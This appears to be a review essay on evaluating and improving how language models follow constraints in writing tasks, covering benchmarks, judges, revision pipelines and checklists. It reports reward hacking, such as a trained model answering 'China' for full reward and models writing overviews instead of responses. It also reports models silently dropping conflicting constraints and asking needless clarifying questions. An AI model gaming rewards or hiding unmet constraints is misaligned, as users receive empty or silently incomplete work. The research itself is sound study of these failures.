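Goldstein and colleagues designed LIFT-Bench, released in October 2026, so that a model would lose marks for neglecting the request. Each of its 784 tasks asks for a document on a topic from Wikipedia, and most include an outline. The constraints apply to particular sections. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and discuss how the championships began. A program checks the first two constraints and an LLM judge checks the third.

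The score for a task with an outline is

0.1 × (share of structure constraints met) + 0.9 × (share of all other constraints met).

Tasks without an outline use only the second part. Tying constraints to sections makes judging easier because the judge is given only the relevant passage. Goldstein and colleagues compared the judge, Gemma 4 31B, with human labels on 305 constraints, 78 of which the answers had failed. The judge caught 10 of the 78 failures when given the whole request and the whole document, and 33 when given only the relevant passage and a short description of the section. It still missed more than half, so LIFT-Bench probably overstates how well models cover the required content.

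A document that satisfied the formatting constraints without saying anything meaningful could score well above zero under Goldstein and colleagues' formula, although they say it would score close to zero. The outline counts for 10% of the score, and the other 90% covers everything else, including program checks for language, capital letters, emojis and word counts. The settings for generating tasks allow equal numbers of program-checked and judged constraints per section. If half of the constraints in the 90% share are program-checked, a document that passed those and the outline but none of the judged constraints would score 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

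The strongest models don't seem to face much of a trade-off on these tasks. With an outline, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 and Kimi K3, an open model, averaged 0.95. The frontier models also scored close to the maximum on required content. Without an outline, when every constraint applied to the whole document, GPT-5.5 fell to 0.71 and Kimi K3 to 0.84, even though those tasks have far fewer constraints. The scope of a constraint evidently matters, as well as the number of constraints. But required content is only part of quality, and a dull or repetitive section could still get full marks.

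The researchers also tested the score as a training reward. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on Pyatkin and colleagues' verifier rewards, its median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word appearing more than four times. The model answered "China" and earned the full reward. Training the same model on LIFT-Bench's companion dataset didn't cause this collapse, even in a version with prompts more like the verifier data.

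On two outside tests, AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, the verifier rewards lowered the model's scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, while LIFT's reward raised them by 0.9 and 0.3. These differences are small. There is better evidence that including the required content in the reward prevented one-word answers, but that is a lower standard than preserving overall quality.

### Cues to be helpful

Separate scores can also show whether an instruction to be helpful reduces compliance with the constraints. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (Baxi, 2025) asked nine models to explain concepts such as photosynthesis and impressionism in exactly 35 words. The prompts ranged from about 2 to 135 words, and three LLM judges scored each answer from 0 to 10 for compliance and for accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly as the prompts grew longer. Compliance averaged about 8 for the shortest and longest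 prompts but 6.5 for prompts of about 27 words.

Baxi then repeated the 27-word condition after removing phrases that encouraged "comprehensive", "detailed" or "helpful" answers. Compliance improved in 71 of 72 trials, and 57 reached a perfect score. GPT-5's explanation of impressionism, for example, shrank from 149 words to 24.

Baxi concludes that the violations come mainly from training models on human preferences, which rewards helpful answers. But the experiment changed only the wording of the prompt, so it can't show the effect of training. The results do suggest that a general instruction to be comprehensive competes with a word limit. This is plausible, and it matters for pipelines because many developers include such instructions in every prompt.

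The size of the effect is uncertain. In the second experiment, the models' original compliance scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the earlier average at the same prompt length was 6.5 out of 10. The models listed in the paper's text also differ from those in its graphs. Baxi calls the 24-word answer near-perfect, but under the scoring guide, an answer 11 words off the target would get only 4 or 5 out of 10. The second experiment's results cover only compliance, so the shorter answers may also have been less complete.

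The correlation between compliance and accuracy was weak (r = 0.193, p = 0.084), and Baxi treats the two as statistically independent. A non-significant result doesn't establish that, particularly when the scores are noisy. The judges agreed closely on compliance, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.90, but poorly on accuracy, at 0.25. Noise weakens a correlation according to

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of compliance scores × reliability of accuracy scores).

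If two measures have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.28 between them would appear as 0.19. The same problem affects any study of revision, because compliance is easier to measure precisely than quality. A real loss in quality is therefore easier to miss than a gain in compliance of the same size.

### Combining the two scores

A single weighted score makes sense when evaluators know how much a violation matters. A company whose software rejects invalid JSON, for example, knows that an answer in the wrong format is worthless. Reinforcement learning also needs a single number to train on. But a weighted score is the wrong tool for testing whether revision sacrifices quality for compliance, because choosing the weights means deciding in advance how much compliance makes up for a given loss of quality.

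Let C and Q be compliance and quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and let λ be the weight on quality:

score = (1 − λ)C + λQ.

Suppose a revision raises compliance from 0.75 to 1 and lowers quality from 0.9 to 0.7. If λ is the weight on quality, the revision scores higher than the draft when (1 − λ) × 0.25 > λ × 0.20, which is true when λ is below about 0.56. A developer who puts 50% of the weight on quality will keep the revision, and one who puts 60% on it will keep the draft. Researchers who want a single figure could report this break-even weight next to the two scores so that readers can apply their own priorities.

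A weighted sum also lets compliance make up for an empty answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek's five numbers score 0.11 for quality, and its answer without the constraint scores 0.93. If the second answer broke the constraint, equal weights would give the five numbers 0.56 and the second answer 0.46. Multiplying compliance (C) by quality (Q) would give them 0.11 and 0, which better reflects that the user could accept neither.

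A stricter alternative is to treat compliance as a requirement. One rule for judges in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) is that a single violation "can disqualify if a compliant alternative exists". The rule suits the paper's example of a request for 20 musical groups from the 2000s, where a group from the 2010s is a wrong answer. If applied rigidly to a draft and its revision, the rule would favour the five numbers over the explanation, because only the numbers comply.

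Making credit for one criterion depend on another may work better. In ComplexBench, an answer that fails the first step of a task gets no credit for the second. When people compared 500 pairs of answers, scores calculated this way agreed with them 61.4% of the time, versus 57.4% when each question counted independently and 51.2% when GPT-4 gave a single mark out of 10. Wen and colleagues apply the rule only to sequences and conditional instructions. An evaluator could extend it so that an answer earns credit for its format only if it does what the user requested.

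He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick with a reward for meeting every criterion, a reward for the share of criteria met, or an equal mix of the two. The model's average scores on AdvancedIF were 58.1, 53.6 and 55.7 respectively, although the category scores for the mixed reward average 52.8. AdvancedIF gives no credit for partial success, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. Even so, the reward for partial success did best on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, with 64.4% against 56.4%.

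## How can a pipeline fix violations without losing quality?

A pipeline can avoid revising drafts that have no real fault, limit how much the refiner changes, recheck every constraint afterwards, and return the original draft if the revision is worse. Researchers have tested these measures separately, mostly on code or open-ended writing. The full combination appears to be untested on prose with explicit constraints, so the case for it rests partly on inference.

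### Revising only on a reliable alarm

By the break-even rule, false alarms do the most harm when most drafts already comply, so a program should detect violations wherever it can check the constraint. *ContextCov* (2026) tested this on coding agents by turning a software project's written rules into executable checks. When the checks ran during the work, 88.3% of the final patches broke no rule, compared with 67.0% without any feedback and 50.3% with an LLM critic. The same checks also supplied the final score, which favors the programs, but that doesn't explain why the LLM critic did worse than no feedback.

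Asking for criticism may be part of the problem. SHL0MS and Hermes Agent (2026) argue in *Autoreason* that a model told to find problems in a document will almost always find some, and will rarely decline to revise. Giving the model permission to stop isn't enough to prevent this. In RefineBench, Lee and colleagues gave the models a keyword to send if nothing was left to improve, yet DeepSeek-R1 still broke many of the checklist items it had satisfied.

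No program can check a constraint such as tone, so a developer could require two separate critics to agree before any rewriting starts. This should reduce false alarms but would miss more real faults. The suggestion is an untested inference from the break-even rule.

### Asking for the smallest edit

The best evidence for small edits comes from code. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two bugs in each of 400 short functions, so they knew the smallest fix in advance. About half of these minimal fixes changed a single token. Frontier models often repaired the bug but rewrote much more of the function. One function needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

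The researchers then asked the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Excess editing, roughly the share of the function changed beyond the necessary fix, fell from 19.5% to 13.1%. It fell in all 50 combinations of model and setting, and the share of functions that passed their tests rose by 2.3 points. DeCRIM's rewriting prompt has no such instruction, and adding one would take almost no effort.

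There is less evidence from prose. *Reviser* (2026) compares small models that write only the changed words (editors) with same-size models that rewrite the whole text (rewriters). One task was to remove biased wording, scored on which words the model kept, added and deleted. At two model sizes, the rewriters scored 49.0 and 57.2, and the editors scored 66.5 and 68.7. Unchanged text scored 69.1, so the editors probably scored higher because they did less damage, not because they made better changes. The rewriters were better at correcting grammar. These models have at most 300 million parameters, so the result may not apply to a capable refiner.

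Asking for minimal changes can also produce poor results. In *Autoreason*, a panel of LLM judges scored five methods after a single pass. A prompt asking for "minimal improvements" came last, averaging 7.6 points out of 35, while a prompt to criticise the document harshly and rewrite it got 29.0. The tasks were open-ended documents, and one first draft, for a go-to-market strategy, was a generic startup plan. Small edits suit a good draft with a local fault, such as the holiday post with one hashtag, but not a vague business plan.

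Some violations can't be fixed with a small edit. Cutting an answer from 250 words to 100 affects all of it, and for a required format such as JSON, it often works better to answer freely and convert the result afterwards. A program can make simpler repairs, such as putting the answer in quotation marks or changing it to lowercase, so the refiner has no chance to alter anything else. This is also an inference, though a fairly safe one.

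Small corrections can also serve as training data. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about how it reasons, such as which language to use. An editor found the first violation in the model's reasoning and replaced it, usually with one or two tokens. The model then continued from the corrected text, and the researchers repeated the process until the reasoning complied. They trained the model mainly on the replacement tokens.

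Compliance rose from 13% to 87% with a fixed set of corrections, and to 97% when the researchers kept collecting new ones during training. Training that rewarded or penalised whole answers reached 64%. Accuracy on the same problems without the reasoning instructions fell from 96% to 95%. On harder mathematics, it fell from 61% to 57% with the fixed set and to 59% with continued collection, so the training largely preserved the model's other skills. The method doesn't carry over directly to revising a finished answer, because everything after the correction is new text.

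### Rechecking constraints the draft had met

The check after each edit should cover every constraint, including those the draft already satisfied. Zhao and colleagues reran DeCRIM with GPT-4o and measured how often it balanced competing constraints. On IFEval, the rate rose from 41.2% without revision to 68.4% with DeCRIM, while their own method reached 84.6%. They attribute the gap to DeCRIM often breaking one constraint while repairing its counterpart, until it ran out of rounds. This is plausible, but they don't report how often it happened.

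Fixing one violation may rarely break another constraint when the constraints are independent and the edits are very small. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) used IFEval's program to check edits aimed at a single violation. In their first pilot, no edit broke a constraint that the draft had met. A recheck is still worth running when a program can do it, because it takes almost no compute. When the critic is a model, each extra check adds a call and another chance of a false alarm.

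### The acceptance rule

Even a small edit can make an answer worse, so the pipeline needs a way to reject bad edits. DeCRIM lacks one, because each new version replaces the last. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) describes the same weakness in programs that write mathematical proofs, where a revision may fix one error but introduce others, and these add up over many rounds. Its remedy is to keep the current best proof unless a comparison favours the new one.

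For constrained writing, the rule could look like this:

```
best = draft
failed = check(draft)               # constraints the draft violates
while failed is not empty and rounds remain:
    new = smallest_edit(best, failed)
    new_failed = check(new)         # every constraint, old and new
    if new_failed is a proper subset of failed
       and not loses(new, draft):   # judge prefers draft in both orders
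        best, failed = new, new_failed
return best, failed                 # "failed" is what to tell the user
```

A revision must fix at least one violation, introduce no new ones, and be judged at least as good as the original draft. A tie is enough because, if two answers are otherwise equally good, the one that meets more constraints is better. Every revision is compared with the original draft because a judge can prefer the second version to the first and the third to the second, yet prefer the first to the third. The judge should see only the request, except when there is a word limit, because the check has already covered compliance.

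The rule could be less strict about new violations. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), which is about translating mathematics into formal language, accepts any version that makes progress with the proof checker, even if other judges find new faults in it. A looser rule helps when two constraints have to change together, but it also lets the pipeline swap one violation for another. It isn't clear whether the strict or the looser rule works better for prose.

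Each round needs one call to the refiner, plus two to the judge if the edit passes the check. If a program does the checking, a quarter of drafts need revision, and the first edit always succeeds, adding the judge raises the average from 1.25 calls per instruction to 1.75. Ten unsuccessful rounds could take up to 30 calls.

The rule also leaves some violations unfixed, and how many depends heavily on how it treats ties. In the earlier reconstruction of DeCRIM's IFEval results with an ideal critic, Mistral repaired about 110 drafts, but only 44 revised answers beat their drafts. If the pipeline had kept only those 44, compliance would have risen from 60.1% to at most 68.2%, instead of 80.4%. If it had also kept ties, compliance would have ended between 68.2% and 80.4%. These estimates apply the rule once, to the final revision, and rely on a weak judge.

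*Refine-n-Judge* (2025), by Cayir, Tao and colleagues, provides direct evidence that a quality gate helps on its own. In its pipeline, Llama 3.3 70B revises an answer, compares the new version with the old one, and stops when it no longer prefers the new one. GPT-4 compared the results with those of a pipeline without a gate. It showed no real preference after one or two rounds, but after more rounds it chose the gated pipeline's answer up to 72.5% of the time, because the ungated pipeline kept revising after quality had begun to fall.

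Cayir and colleagues also repeated the gate's comparisons with the answers in random order. The judge always confirmed its preference for the first revision over the draft. But when it compared the last version it had accepted with the one it had rejected, it confirmed its choice only about half the time, so the exact stopping point is close to random. This probably does little harm if the two versions are almost equally good, though the study doesn't show that they were.

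*Autoreason* uses a gate that needs more model calls. In each pass, three fresh judges rank the unchanged document, a revision, and a combination of the two, without knowing which is which. The unchanged document wins ties, and the loop stops when it wins twice in a row. With Claude Haiku 3.5, this method got a perfect score from the final judges on three tasks, while ordinary revision loops left the documents worse than the first drafts. The advantage shrank with stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 60% of programming problems regardless of the method. A pass takes about six calls, and a typical task takes 60 to 150.

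Both studies mainly tested a quality gate without a separate constraint check, so the case for combining the gate with a check is an inference. A test of the combination would need a different judge for the final evaluation, because the gate would already have removed every revision that its own judge rated poorly.

### Can a model judge edits to its own draft?

The model that wrote the draft is the cheapest gate to run. But models are known to favour their own text when they judge quality, so it may favour its draft over a corrected version. Guey and Bougault tested this with four models that are now dated: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. They collected 85 drafts that broke an IFEval constraint. For each draft, they found a small edit that, according to IFEval's program, fixed a violation without breaking any other constraint.

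The model that wrote each draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation. Both could see the user's task, but the researchers didn't tell them that a program had verified the edit. Each model decided three times.

Models rejected 15.3% of the edits to their own drafts, while fresh readers rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no detectable self-preference, though the study could have missed a small effect. The results for individual models are hard to interpret because their rejection rates ranged only from 13.7% to 17.5%, while those of their fresh readers ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. How strict the reader is could therefore matter more than whether it wrote the draft.

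At these rates, a pipeline that used the author as its only gate would reject about 15 of every 100 successful repairs. Not all of those rejections would be mistakes. In 38 of the 39 cases where an author rejected an edit, its stated reason was a flaw in the edit, not a preference for the original. One edit, for instance, added a required name to a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme. A quality gate is meant to catch that kind of damage, which IFEval's program can't detect.

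The study supports letting the author decide whether to accept a simple repair. But every edit in the main experiment was a verified fix, so a model that accepted everything would have had a perfect record, and we still don't know whether authors reject harmful revisions. Until someone tests this, it is safer to run the quality comparison in a new conversation, even if the same model does the judging, because in Pan and colleagues' essay experiment the judge's scores rose above human scores when the judge shared a conversation with the author.

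How edits are presented also affects whether models accept them. In the first pilot, Guey and Bougault showed the models several similar edits at once, and the models accepted about 44% of them. In roughly half of the rejections, the stated reason was that another edit had already solved the problem. When the researchers showed one edit per draft in the second pilot, acceptance rose to 84%.

### Checklists that improve both measures

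A pipeline can also raise compliance and quality together by turning the instruction into yes-or-no questions that cover the request as well as the constraints. Cook and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in TICK, which uses a model-written checklist to evaluate answers, and STICK, in which the model uses a checklist to improve its own answers. According to *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), their work showed that such checklists can help frontier models while they are answering.

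RefineBench later tested the same idea, and the complete checklist more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate. The models were told in the prompt not to format their responses as answers to the individual checklist questions, which could satisfy the checklist without giving users what they wanted. But RefineBench's checklists draw on reference answers, so a checklist made from the instruction alone would probably help less.

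*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* uses checklists for training. For each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read answers of varying quality and write a checklist of the ways they could fail. The same model then scored two new answers to each instruction on every checklist item, with help from a program on items that code could check exactly. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

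| Source of the training preferences | IFEval: all constraints met (%) | FollowBench: all constraints met (%) | Arena-Hard, controlled for style (%) | AlpacaEval 2, controlled for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| The same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |

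Only the checklists caused no loss on any test, though their gains are mostly small and the improvement on IFEval's strict score is negligible. The reward model raised judged quality further but lowered compliance, the reverse of the usual trade-off. When training started from a version of the model without instruction tuning, however, the checklists raised IFEval from 30.5% to 35.9% but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 24.1% to 21.6%.

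A checklist doesn't rule out reward hacking. In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers therefore added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, for whether the answer addressed the request directly and in a suitable tone. Like mixed rewards and CALIF, this puts the request back into the training signal. A critic's list of constraints could easily include the same item, though its effect there is untested.

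Compliance and helpfulness also both rose with a more recent method from Zhao and colleagues, which adds clarifying instructions in advance. If a user wants something comprehensive in 200 words, for example, the added instructions might be to use short sections with bullet points for the key details. In the linguists' blind ratings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compliance rose from 3.35 to 4.38 out of 5 and its helpfulness from 4.22 to 4.42, and both had also risen for GPT-4o.

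The linguists' overall rating for Claude also rose, from 3.79 to 4.40. This rating appears to be calculated from the compliance and helpfulness ratings, because it equals their average, apart from rounding, for every model and method in the study. Most of the rise comes from compliance, so the small gain in helpfulness is better evidence that quality didn't suffer.

### Constraints that conflict or cannot be met

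Revision cannot make an email have both exactly five sentences and at least ten. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice contradictions like this and whether they tell the user. The researchers wrote 100 requests, had GPT-4o add six types of constraint to each, and then added constraints that contradicted the existing ones. Human annotators checked the results.

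The best models did well when asked directly whether an instruction contained a conflict. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87.3 and GPT-4o had 84.9. But when the models were only given the instruction, most of them didn't mention the conflict. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, alerting the user in 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% and chose its own solution, with an explanation, in the other 9%.

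If a model answers without mentioning the conflict, the user won't be told that it dropped a constraint. The choice of which constraint to drop may also be arbitrary, since the models tended to follow whichever of two conflicting constraints came later. *VCIFBench* (2026) also found that models rarely mentioned the conflict when given contradictory instructions about videos. In 94.1% of the responses examined, the model went ahead without recognising the conflict, and 60.5% satisfied a convenient subset of the constraints.

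Prompting models to look for conflicts first also makes them ask needless questions. With such a prompt, GPT-4o requested clarification for 96% of the instructions with one conflict, up from 1%, but also for 40% of the instructions with none. The other three models requested it needlessly for 22% to 53% of the instructions without conflicts. If 5% of real instructions contained a conflict, GPT-4o would request clarification 428 times per 1,000 instructions at these rates, and only 48 of those requests would be justified.

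A pipeline can wait to ask a model whether constraints conflict until its own record of checks shows that repairing one constraint keeps breaking another, or that the same constraint still fails after two or three attempts. A conflict is much more likely at that point than it was at the start. This is an inference, as ConInstruct didn't test models on instructions that a refiner had already failed to satisfy.

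A pipeline needs a strict definition of conflicting constraints, because a model may call a constraint impossible when it is only difficult. *SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, counts a case as a conflict only if the constraints are provably incompatible, such as a request for one sentence and three paragraphs. A tight word limit doesn't qualify. *ORPilot* (2026), a tool that turns business problems into mathematical models, proposes a similar distinction. The tool should try again if it has modelled the problem wrongly, but if the user's requirements contradict each other, it should stop and identify the smallest set that conflicts. For now, it retries in both cases.

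When constraints contradict each other, telling the user is better than revising again, since further revision can't succeed and may damage the answer. Telling the user is often better when constraints are just hard to meet, too. In DeCRIM's test on IFEval with an ideal critic, about half of the flagged drafts still failed after eight rounds. A user could have resolved many of those cases in seconds by dropping a constraint that didn't matter. Another round makes more sense when each attempt gets closer to meeting the constraints, or when a violation would make the answer useless.

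A message about an unmet constraint should name the constraint and come with the best version so far, so that a user who doesn't care about the constraint can use that version. If software will read the answer, the pipeline has to send the message separately, because adding a note to a JSON response would break the format.
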